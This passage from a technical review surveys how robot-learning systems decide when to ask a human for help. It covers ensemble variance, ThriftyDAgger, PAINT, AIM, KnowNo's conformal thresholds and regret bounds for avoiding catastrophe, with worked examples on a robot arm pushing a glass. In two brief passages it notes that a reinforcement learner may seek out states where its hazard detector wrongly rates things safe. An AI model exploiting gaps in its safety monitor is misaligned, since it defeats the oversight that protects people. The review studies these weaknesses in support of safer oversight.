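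Ensembles need only demonstrations, but engineers have to train and run several networks instead of one. Their main failure is that the networks can agree on a bad action, because they all learn from the same recordings. Rudner and colleagues found that combining several networks did not fix overconfidence in unfamiliar states. The networks may also disagree when several actions are safe, for example if the demonstrator sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly does one thing in each state.

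Their other assumption, that experts stay away from danger, fails when the task is dangerous. If the mark is near the edge of the table, every demonstration ends near the edge. The ensemble's predictions then agree closely in the states where a small error breaks the glass.

### A familiar state can still be dangerous

*Uncertainty* concerns how reliably the policy can choose the right action, while *risk* concerns how likely harm is if it acts. Either can be high when the other is low. If someone puts a new cloth on the table, the camera images are unlike any in the recordings and the ensemble's predictions diverge, but a glass in the middle of the table is as safe as before. The last push towards the edge is much more dangerous, even though it closely resembles what is in the recordings.

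Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, estimate risk from how fast people move. Demonstrators slow down where there is little room for error, so their speed shows where precision matters even if the recordings contain no collisions. A network learns the mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ of the demonstrator's speed in each state. The signal divides the ensemble's variance by their sum:

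$$\text{Risk}(s) = \frac{\sigma^2(s)}{\mu_v(s) + \sigma_v(s)}$$

If the sum is 10 in the middle of the table and 1 near the edge, the same variance counts ten times as much near the edge.

They tested this in a simulation where an agent had to pass through two gaps without touching the walls, with an expert taking over on request. Each method's threshold flagged about 20% of the states in the training data, so both had roughly the same tendency to ask for help. During training, 73% of attempts succeeded with ensemble variance alone and 96% with the combined signal. However, the expert was a program written to slow down near walls, which guaranteed that the cue would be there.

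The trial on a real robot arm is better evidence because people gave the demonstrations. Four people with robotics experience taught the arm two assembly tasks, one with a clearance of only 2 mm. With ensemble variance, about 40% of attempts during training succeeded on each task. With the combined signal, every attempt succeeded, and the average number of interventions fell from 16.5 to 10.5 on one task and from 20.3 to 16 on the other. The conditions were favourable, since the participants had practised until they succeeded consistently and the thresholds flagged half of the training states.

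The method depends on careful demonstrators. Oh and Matsubara acknowledge that if a person hurries past the edge, the method treats precision as unimportant there. Multiplying the two quantities can also hide errors. If all the networks predict the same bad push, the variance is close to zero, and so is the signal, however slowly the demonstrator moved.

### Variance of the return

Both uncertainty and risk affect how much the return from a given state could vary. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He et al., 2023) uses this variance to decide when to ask. Unlike the methods above, its method trains the policy by reinforcement learning and needs no expert during training.

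A reinforcement learner already estimates $Q$, the expected return. Their method also estimates $M$, the expected *square* of the return, and computes

$$\text{Var}(R) = M(s,a) - Q(s,a)^2$$

The learner can update $M$ from experience just as it updates $Q$. The return is the current reward plus the discounted return from the next step, $R = r + \gamma R'$. Squaring both sides gives the target for the update:

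$$M(s,a) \leftarrow r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the best action there. (The paper prints the middle term without the factor $r$, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose the arm earns 1 if the glass reaches the mark and 0 if it falls, without discounting. If the chance of success is $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. It is highest, at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely. It falls to 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9, but also when $p$ is 0.1, and it is zero when failure is certain. With a threshold of 0.2, the arm asks only if its chance of success is between about 28% and 72%.

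Singi and colleagues argue that help makes less difference when the outcome is certain. This is true when a robot arm has already dropped a glass, but not when the arm is certain to fail without help and a person could still save the glass. An arm that asks only when the outcome is uncertain won't ask in that state, where help is worth most. An engineer could cover this case by having the arm also request help whenever its expected return is low.

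They tested the method on small grids where the agent had to reach a goal. In two of them, the agent often slipped in a random direction, while the expert never slipped. On a grid with traps, the variance was high next to the traps, and the agent did about as well as a second agent that had learned when to ask by calling the expert about 70,000 times during training. On a grid with a risky shortcut, the second agent did better because it had learned to walk towards places where the expert would help, while the agent that used variance had learned to avoid them.

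When the agent trains without an expert, nobody prevents its failures. The agent learned where the traps were by entering them, which ended the episode. A robot that handles a real glass would have to do this part of its training in simulation or with a foam block instead of the glass. The variance is also a learned estimate, so it can be wrong in states the agent has rarely visited.

### Recognising states with no way back

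One can ask a person which states were bad instead of inferring danger from returns. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to recognise *irreversible* states, which they define as those the robot cannot leave without outside help. This definition covers more than catastrophes. For example, it includes states in which a foam block is on the floor.

Labelling every state one by one would take far too long, but within one attempt, every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. The person therefore only has to find the first irreversible state, which she can do by repeatedly checking the midpoint of the remaining stretch. If a glass fell at step 700 of a 1,000-step attempt, she checks step 500, where it is still on the table, then step 750, where it is on the floor, and so on. She can label all 1,000 steps with about 10 checks.

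The method, PAINT, uses the classifier to lower the Q-values of actions that lead to irreversible states, so the agent learns to avoid them. It also requests a reset when the classifier estimates less than a 50% chance that the current state is reversible. The person resets the scene and labels the recent states at the same time.

In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets and about 1,000 labels on a task of moving a mug, and 124 resets and about 2,100 labels on a peg-insertion task, or roughly one reset for every 25,000 steps. On a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back, it needed about 8,700 labels for 3 million steps, while a comparison method needed a label for every step.

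The robot asks for help after it has entered the irreversible state. This works if the arm has dropped a foam block, because nothing is lost and the arm just cannot continue alone. If it has dropped a glass, the request comes too late to prevent the damage. To prevent the fall, the arm would have to ask when the *next* state is likely to be irreversible. The lowered Q-values contain some of this information, but PAINT's experiments did not use them to ask early. Recovery RL uses similar labels to estimate future risk.

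Xie and colleagues warn that the classifier can also fail when irreversible states first appear late in training. With no earlier examples of these states, it may label them reversible and greatly delay the request. In some experiments, the agent moved at random after making a request, to collect more varied examples. The random movement sped up learning in a simulated maze but would be unwise on a table with broken glass.

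### ThriftyDAgger: asking about novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger requests help if a state is either unfamiliar or risky, so each test can catch states that the other misses. Hoque and colleagues first train an ensemble of five networks to imitate the human, each on a different random sample of the demonstrations. The *novelty* of a state is the variance of the networks' proposed actions, averaged over the action's dimensions.

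For risk, they train an estimate $\hat{Q}_G$ of the probability that the policy will reach the goal, slightly discounted for delay:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}_G(s,a)$$

The training target for $\hat{Q}_G$ is 1 in a goal state. In any other state, it is $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next state and the action the policy would take there. With the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.9999, a certain success 100 steps away still counts as 0.99. The estimate has to distinguish states where the policy is likely to succeed from states where it isn't, but it needn't be precise enough to choose actions.

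Training the estimate requires failed attempts, so the researchers ran the policy without help for ten attempts after every 2,000 steps of training in their main simulation. Oh and Matsubara criticise the method for needing these failures, saying that a robot would need hundreds of collisions to learn the estimate properly. In their comparison in the gap simulation, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 78% of attempts during training, only slightly more than ensemble variance alone.

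The estimate also treats every failure alike. An arm stuck harmlessly in a corner with a 50% chance of finishing has a risk of 0.5, while an arm at the edge with a 95% chance of success has a risk of only 0.05, even if failing there means breaking the glass. For safety, it would make sense to estimate the chance of an incident instead, as Recovery RL does.

The user chooses a budget $\alpha$, the share of steps at which the robot should request help. The software then sets the novelty threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of novelty across all states the policy has visited, and sets the risk threshold the same way. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 5,000 recorded states, the 50 most novel and the 50 riskiest states lie above the thresholds. These two groups may not overlap, so the total number of requests can be up to twice the budget. In the simulated test, the robot requested help because of novelty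 at 1.15% of steps and because of risk at 0.79%.

Setting the threshold from a budget, so that the robot asks about the 1% of states with the highest variance, saves the engineer from guessing what variance counts as high. But the threshold then depends on how states compare with each other, not on how dangerous they are. If a policy is dangerous in 10% of its states, a 1% budget covers at most a tenth of them, and if the policy is safe everywhere, the robot still asks about the top 1%. A budget does limit interruptions, which a threshold set from the severity of possible harm or from error rates on held-out examples does not.

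The person keeps control until two conditions hold. Her action and the policy's must differ by less than the average difference in states where she has been in control, and the risk must be below its median over the visited states. Suppose the arm requests help at a risk of 0.6 and the median is 0.2. If the risk near the edge varies between 0.55 and 0.65, a single threshold of 0.6 would switch control back and forth at almost every step. Because the risk must fall below 0.2, the person moves the glass well away from the edge before the arm takes over again.

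After each episode, the policy learns from all the steps the person has controlled. The software then updates the risk estimate and recalculates the thresholds.

### What ThriftyDAgger achieved, and at what cost

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated peg-insertion task, where a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Every method started from 30 demonstrations except cloning, which received 45 to make up for having no interventions. HG-DAgger is the human-gated version. "Alone" means nobody helped the trained policy, and "with help" means it could still hand over control.

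| Method | Interventions in training | Human-controlled steps, out of 10,000 | Training attempts that succeeded | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | none | none | none | 24/100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 48/73 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 37/67 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 83/83 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 76/86 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

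Without human help, ThriftyDAgger's policy performed better than the others, and with help it succeeded in all 20 attempts. Both the novelty and risk signals contributed, since removing either one reduced unaided success to 49 out of 100. With help, the version without the risk signal succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and the version without the novelty signal in 12. Twenty attempts are too few to establish a low failure rate, and the person controlled about a fifth of the steps.

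Counting the demonstrations, ThriftyDAgger also learned from about 70% more human actions than cloning did. The person controlled 42% of the training steps with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 17% with HG-DAgger, because its stricter rule for handing back control makes each intervention longer. Some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage probably comes from this extra data rather than from better timing.

Whether ThriftyDAgger saves the person any effort depends on how much time is lost to each interruption. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden as the time lost in each switch plus the time spent in control. ThriftyDAgger had 250 fewer interventions than SafeDAgger but 2,613 more human-controlled steps, so it was less of a burden only if the time lost to each interruption exceeds that of about 10 steps of control. It had about as many interventions as LazyDAgger and four times as many human-controlled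 steps, so it was more of a burden than LazyDAgger no matter how much time is lost to each interruption.

The column of training attempts matters most for safety during training. No attempts failed when a person watched continuously, while 10 of 86 failed with ThriftyDAgger. Failure here only meant running out of time, but if each failure had broken a glass, continuous watching would clearly have been safer.

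The researchers also trained a physical surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs using only camera images. Without human help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, the human-gated policy in 10, and the cloned policy, which was trained only on the initial demonstrations, in none. With help, ThriftyDAgger and the human-gated version both succeeded in all 15.

In another study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the peg task. Between requests, they played a card-matching game that stood in for other work, except in the human-gated condition, where they watched the robots continuously. Each session lasted 350 steps, and the table gives averages per session.

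| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Completed tasks | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | no card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People intervened once every 44 steps with ThriftyDAgger, compared with once every 16 with SafeDAgger, and the robots completed three times as many tasks. People also did better with ThriftyDAgger than when they watched all three robots themselves, which suggests that a good signal for when to ask is most valuable when one person can't follow everything.

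Part of the difference from SafeDAgger comes from the thresholds, though. SafeDAgger used its inventors' recommended value, which flagged about 20% of states on this task, while ThriftyDAgger's budget was 1%. The study therefore compares complete methods and doesn't show how SafeDAgger's signal would perform with a 1% budget.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

ThriftyDAgger's policy learned only by imitating the person. The same signals may work for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but this is an inference, and Hoque and colleagues leave it to future work. The risk estimate should transfer fairly easily because it resembles the value functions that reinforcement learners already use. Novelty is harder to transfer because exploration deliberately takes the robot to new states.

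The budget could then keep the arm from asking more often as the danger grows. If exploration leads the arm to many more unfamiliar states near the edge, the thresholds will rise, because they are quantiles of the states it has visited, and the arm will still ask on about the same share of steps. A reinforcement learner may also find states that the detector wrongly rates as safe and return to them for reward, as the Road Runner program did with its Blocker.

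Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, provide some evidence that deferral can work with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, at least once that policy is fixed. The policy steered a simulated robot through buildings. A second, small network used the policy's internal representation of the camera image to decide at each step whether to ask for help. They also trained this network by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for asking. A route-planning program stood in for the person.

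In buildings new to the robot, the policy reached its goal in 52% of attempts alone and 91% with an expert's help. The expert took about 30% of the steps. Doubling the penalty reduced the expert's share to 13%, but success fell to 62%. In a different simulator, where a real person helped, success rose from 7% to 93%, and she took 23% of the steps. One person familiar with the building gave all this help, and the results measure arrival at the goal, not collisions.

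### Learning when an expert would intervene

A policy improves during training, so a state that once required help may stop requiring it. An ensemble can be slow to reflect this, or can fail to detect that the policy still makes mistakes in familiar states. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) illustrates both problems in a driving simulator. In one case, the car in front suddenly turned right. The human expert considered an intervention necessary, but the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold and did not predict the safety violation. In another, the policy could already handle a curve safely, but the variance was high enough to trigger a request for help.

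The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) starts with two episodes in which the expert decides when to intervene. It then trains a score that is high for actions the expert would probably override. In states where the expert took control, AIM labels her action −1, and it labels the policy's current action +1 if that action differs from hers by more than a threshold. When the policy has learned to act as she does, the +1 labels disappear and the score in those states falls.

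A Q-learning-style update passes scores back to earlier states, so the policy can ask before it makes the mistake. Without this update, the trained policy's success rate in the driving tests fell from 82% to 57%.

Cai and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 steps of an expert's attention. In human-gated training, the steps the expert spent watching counted towards this limit. The share under expert control is a share of all training steps.

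| Method | Driving: success | Driving: steps under expert control | Grid navigation: success | Grid navigation: steps under expert control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 61% | 45% | 20% | 12% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 55% | 38% | 36% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 21% | 42% | 27% |
| AIM | 82% | 24% | 63% | 9% |

The expert succeeded in 84% of the driving tests and 78% of the grid tests. On the grid, AIM reached a higher success rate with about 400 expert actions than ThriftyDAgger did with 2,000. In driving, AIM used about 1,900 expert actions and ThriftyDAgger used 2,000, so the gain there came mainly from more useful help rather than less help. On a simple test road, AIM requested help only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger also requested it on stretches it had driven many times.

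The expert in these experiments was a trained neural policy, not a person, and in the first two episodes it intervened whenever its action differed enough from the learner's. AIM's labels use the same rule, so the results show that AIM works well when the expert intervenes for the reason AIM assumes. People are less consistent, as the GAINS experiment with repeated videos showed.

AIM also shares SafeDAgger's main weakness, which is that the size of a difference from the expert does not reliably indicate how much harm it will do. Its threshold is again a quantile, set so that about 5% of the policy's recorded states score above it. Requests therefore become rarer only if new states score lower than the recorded ones.

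### Choosing a signal

The choice of signal depends first on whether failures are acceptable while the robot learns. Disagreement, novelty and demonstrators' speed can be learned from safe recordings, so they are available before the first failure. The other signals require examples of bad outcomes or of an expert stepping in.

| Signal | Data needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
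| Predicted difference from the expert (SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger) | States labelled with the expert's actions | One extra network, and a threshold to tune | Misses small differences that cause harm |
| Ensemble variance (EnsembleDAgger) | Demonstrations | Several networks | Misses familiar dangers and shared mistakes, and asks in new but harmless states |
| Ensemble variance divided by demonstrators' speed | Demonstrations at a natural pace | Several networks and a speed model | Misses dangers that demonstrators rushed past |
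| Variance of the return | Trial and error, including failures | One extra value estimate | Doesn't ask when failure is certain |
| Classifier of irreversible states (PAINT) | Visits to such states, and about a thousand labels or more | A person's time for labels and resets | Asks after the damage is done |
| Novelty or risk of failure (ThriftyDAgger) | Demonstrations, interventions and unassisted attempts | Several networks, a risk estimate and long interventions | Treats stalling and breakage alike |
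| Predicted override (AIM) | Demonstrations of when to intervene, with corrections | One extra value estimate, and two episodes of watching | Misses small differences that cause harm |

An engineer could start the robot arm on a foam block and let the block fall often enough to train a risk estimate. She could then switch to the glass and have the arm ask for help when either this estimate or the ensemble's variance is high. The block would have to slide much like the glass, because a risk estimate learned on a block that grips the table would be too low for a glass that slips.

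## Setting the threshold for asking, and what can be guaranteed

A risk estimate is of little use until someone decides how much risk justifies an interruption. ThriftyDAgger avoids this decision by using a fixed budget for how often the robot asks, regardless of how dangerous the task is. If engineers can roughly estimate how much worse an incident is than an interruption, they can calculate a threshold instead.

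### The price of an interruption

Let $p$ be the probability of an incident if the policy acts, and $r$ the probability if the person acts. An incident costs $C$ and a request costs $c$, in the same units. Acting alone has an expected cost of $pC$. Asking has an expected cost of $c + rC$, because the person can also make mistakes. The arm should therefore ask when

$$(p - r)\,C > c$$

which is the same as $p > r + c/C$. Suppose a broken glass of acid costs 10,000, a request costs 5, and the person breaks the glass in 1 push out of 5,000, so that $r = 0.0002$. The arm should then ask whenever $p$ exceeds 0.0007, or about 1 in 1,400. If it pushes a foam block instead and a fall costs only 10, the threshold rises to just over 0.5, so it should ask only if the block will probably fall.

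However large $C$ is, the threshold never drops below $r$, because there is no point in asking a person who is no safer than the policy. The rule treats each decision separately, but during training an answer also improves the policy in similar states, which is a reason to ask somewhat more often than the rule suggests.

The rule works only if the estimate of $p$ is *calibrated*, meaning that about 2 in every 1,000 pushes rated at 0.002 break the glass. If the true probability is 0.002 but the arm estimates 0.0005, it doesn't ask, and the expected cost is 20 instead of 7, or 13,000 more over 1,000 such pushes. If the true probability is 0.0002 but the arm estimates 0.0008, it asks, and the expected cost is 7 instead of 2, or 5,000 more over 1,000 such pushes. A needless request never adds more than $c$ to the expected cost if the person is at least as safe as the policy, while a missed one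 can add nearly $C$, so it is better to overestimate $p$ when in doubt.

Calibration is difficult to check at such low probabilities. If $p$ is 0.0007, 10,000 unassisted pushes will break about 7 glasses, but 7 would also be unsurprising if the true probability were 0.0004 or 0.001. The test also causes the incidents that the threshold should prevent.

### Why most requests are needless

When danger is rare, most requests are needless, as in the earlier example of the arm's 109 daily requests. The share that the arm needed to make depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 is again dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of the dangerous decisions but raises a false alarm on 2% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 decisions, it catches 95 dangerous ones, misses 5 and flags 1,998 safe ones. The share of needed requests is

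$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.045$$

or 95 out of 2,093. Catching every dangerous decision would raise this share only to 4.8%. For half of the requests to be necessary, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

The share of requests that are necessary also shrinks as the policy improves. If training makes danger ten times rarer and the detector stays the same, the person receives almost as many requests as before, but only about 0.5% of them are necessary.

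Asking can still be worthwhile when only a small share of requests catch a dangerous decision. If every dangerous decision causes an incident when the policy acts alone, then at the prices above, the 2,093 requests cost 10,465 and the 95 catches save nearly 950,000. If an incident cost 100 instead of 10,000, the same catches would save about 9,500, less than the requests cost.

### Conformal calibration in KnowNo

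These calculations use probabilities that engineers seldom know. *Conformal prediction* sets a threshold from held-out examples instead, and it limits the error rate even if the model's own probabilities are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. The system, KnowNo, asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous, for example when someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

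The language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probability for each letter is that option's score. Ren and colleagues score letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

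Calibration requires scenarios in which someone has marked the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400. For each scenario $i$, the software calculates a *nonconformity score*

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

where $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's probability for the right option $y_i$. The score is high when the model considered the right option unlikely. Let $\varepsilon$ be the failure rate that the user will accept. The software sorts the $N$ scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. With 400 scenarios and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, this is the 341st score.

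In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least $1 - \hat q$. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the person the options and asks her to choose. Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.8, so the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

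The guarantee holds if the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 341st calibration score is at least 341/401, or about 85%. When it is no higher, the right option is among those that remain, and either the robot carries it out or the person picks it.

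This figure is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a worse result. KnowNo compensates by using a stricter target. With 400 scenarios, aiming for a failure rate of about 11% gives 99% confidence that the true rate is at most 15%.

Tasks with several steps need a further change, because each choice affects what the robot sees next. If a robot had an independent 85% chance of choosing correctly at each of five steps, it would get all five right only 44% of the time. KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one example and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. If that probability passes the cut-off, the right options at all the other steps do too.

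### What KnowNo's guarantee costs and covers

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, and the other picked up and put away objects in an office kitchen. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a chosen level. They set that level so that both methods chose the right plan equally often.

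| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, every trial |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
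| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | none |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan and asked for help less often than Simple Set, but it still needed help in most trials. How often it asks depends on the language model. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, the system still chose the right plan 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of scenarios. The guarantee holds with a poor model because the system asks the person for help more often.

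In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plan, that the text describes the scene correctly, and that the person answers faithfully.

A larger problem for safety is that the guarantee averages over all scenarios. If 1 scenario in 1,000 is dangerous, a robot could choose wrongly in every dangerous scenario and still meet a 99% target. The failure rate also counts very different outcomes equally. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave is a failure, but so is a case where the person sees that none of the options is right and stops the robot.

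Stricter targets require many more calibration scenarios. To be 99% certain that the failure rate is below 0.07%, the figure from the acid example, engineers would need a minimum of about 6,600. With only that many, they would have to set the threshold at the worst score among them, so the robot would probably ask very often. Ren and colleagues took about 1.5 hours to label 400 single-step scenarios, so labelling 6,600 at the same rate would take about 25 hours.

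### Choosing between acting, asking and retraining

A robot may misunderstand an instruction, or understand it but lack the skill to carry it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, calibrate for both problems together. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), uses a policy trained on demonstrations to propose ten movement sequences. A learned model of the environment predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words, for example that the cup ends up in the left bin. A vision-language model then judges which description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option.

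Conformal calibration again determines which options remain. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a question in words, such as which bin the person means. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control of the arm. The person's corrections then train a small network that adjusts the original policy's actions in later attempts. This saves effort because answering a question about which bin they meant is faster than taking over the arm. A takeover is still needed when the robot can't insert the block, since a verbal answer wouldn't help.

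UPS keeps every option that fits the instruction, while KnowNo only needs to keep one. If someone says "move the cup to a bin", either bin fits, but the person may have a preference, so UPS should keep both and ask.

The vision-language model tends to be overconfident, so UPS has it list what the user might mean, give each meaning a probability, and then judge the options under each meaning. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. If UPS asked the model to choose directly, the model would give "none of the above" almost no probability. If the model first gives a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" receives about 10%, because no proposal suits a left-handed user.

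Yuan and colleagues calibrated the method on 80 examples with a target of 85%. When a robot was given ambiguous instructions for putting a cup in a bin, steering without calibration raised success by 15 percentage points over the original policy. Calibration with clarifying questions added another 15 points, and retraining added 15 more. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a 15-point gain is a difference of only 3 trials. Across clear and ambiguous instructions combined, the final success rate was 85%. It was slightly lower for inserting a block and for a simulated task, where the results of contact were harder to predict.

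The next table gives the share of steps in which a person intervened.

| Task | UPS | Human-gated (HG-DAgger) | Ensemble variance (EnsembleDAgger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

These figures count a clarifying question as one step, however long the answer takes, and exclude the time a person spends watching in human-gated training. They also depend on accurate predictions of each movement's effect, which the guarantee assumes.

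### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after retraining because the policy now proposes different movements, so the old threshold may no longer be right. The counting argument works only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases.

Suppose an engineer calibrates the arm on a dry table, where the right push passes the cut-off in 85% of cases, and someone then spills water. On the wet table, the right push may pass in only 60% of cases. In many of the other cases, a single wrong push passes and the arm makes it without asking. The failure rate has risen from 15% to 40%, but the arm's confidence may not have changed.

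The size of the loss depends on how common the new cases are. If they make up a share $w$ of the total, the success rate could drop from $1-\varepsilon$ to $(1-w)(1-\varepsilon)$. With $w = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, that is a drop from 85% to 76.5%. The average changes only moderately, but all of the additional failures occur in the new cases.

In reinforcement learning, training causes distribution shift because each update changes which states the arm visits. Training can also favour states where the detector fails, as when the Road Runner program found a place where its Blocker failed. A threshold calibrated before training therefore has no guarantee afterwards. To recalibrate, engineers need new labelled cases, including some where the arm did not ask, because those include its most confident mistakes. The cost rule has the same weakness, because an estimate of $p$ learned on a dry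 table will be too low on a wet one.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Some theorists avoid relying on a fixed source of cases by letting an adversary influence which cases the learner meets. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that receives one input after another and either acts or asks a mentor. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the probability that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe on input $x_t$ at step $t$, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The product of these probabilities is the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and the learner's:

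$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where $\pi^m(x)$ is the action the mentor would take on input $x$.

The usual goal, an average loss per step that approaches zero, is too weak here. With a risk of 0.001 at every step, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. They also assume that the learner never observes $\mu$, since it can't tell from a glass staying on the table how likely the glass was to fall.

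The learner needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to inputs it has not asked about. For this, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Taking the action that the mentor would choose for a similar input $x'$ therefore raises the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. Suppose $L$ is 0.02 per centimetre and the mentor has shown how to push a glass that stands 5 cm from the edge. If the arm makes the same push when the glass is 5.5 cm from the edge, the risk rises by at most one percentage point.

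The distance has to reflect danger as well as appearance. A glass of acid and a glass of water may be in the same position, but the inputs describing them must be far apart. The learner doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure distances correctly.

### Why asking rarely is unsafe in general

Local generalisation isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means there are problems in which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause one.

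The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the next. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with $L = 1$, a million steps and 10,000 sections, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 times never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections. It spends about 900,000 steps in those sections and guesses wrong about half the time. These roughly 450,000 wrong actions reduce its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

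The mentor's policy in this example is extremely irregular, since the right action can change from one tiny section to the next. People mostly follow simpler rules, and Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can ask for help only rarely and still be safe if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

### When rare requests can be safe

When policies choose between two actions, one measure of a class's simplicity is its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Suppose every policy in the class pushes a glass away from the edge if it is closer than some distance, which varies between policies, and towards the edge otherwise. For one glass, the class contains a policy for each push. For two glasses at different distances, no policy in the class pushes the nearer one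 towards the edge and the farther one away from it, so the VC dimension is 1.

If the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires the inputs to be *smooth*, which means the adversary cannot concentrate them too heavily in any small region. If the *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure, is finite, the inputs need not be smooth, and the adversary may choose each one freely after seeing what the learner has done.

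The algorithm asks the mentor for help in two situations. First, it asks at random moments and reduces the weight it gives to candidate policies that disagree with her. This limits how many mistakes it makes. Second, before acting, it finds the nearest input on which the mentor took the same action, and asks for help when that input is too far from the current one. This limits how much risk each mistake adds. Because the comparison depends on the action as well as the input, a robot arm about to push a glass over the edge of a table will ask even if it has seen many glasses there, as long as the mentor always pushed them away from the edge.

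If $n$ numbers describe each input, regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of steps with a request as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. With $n = 1$, halving the regret takes about 8 times as many steps, and halving the request rate about 64 times as many.

Low regret means only that the learner is nearly as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

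### Irreversible environments

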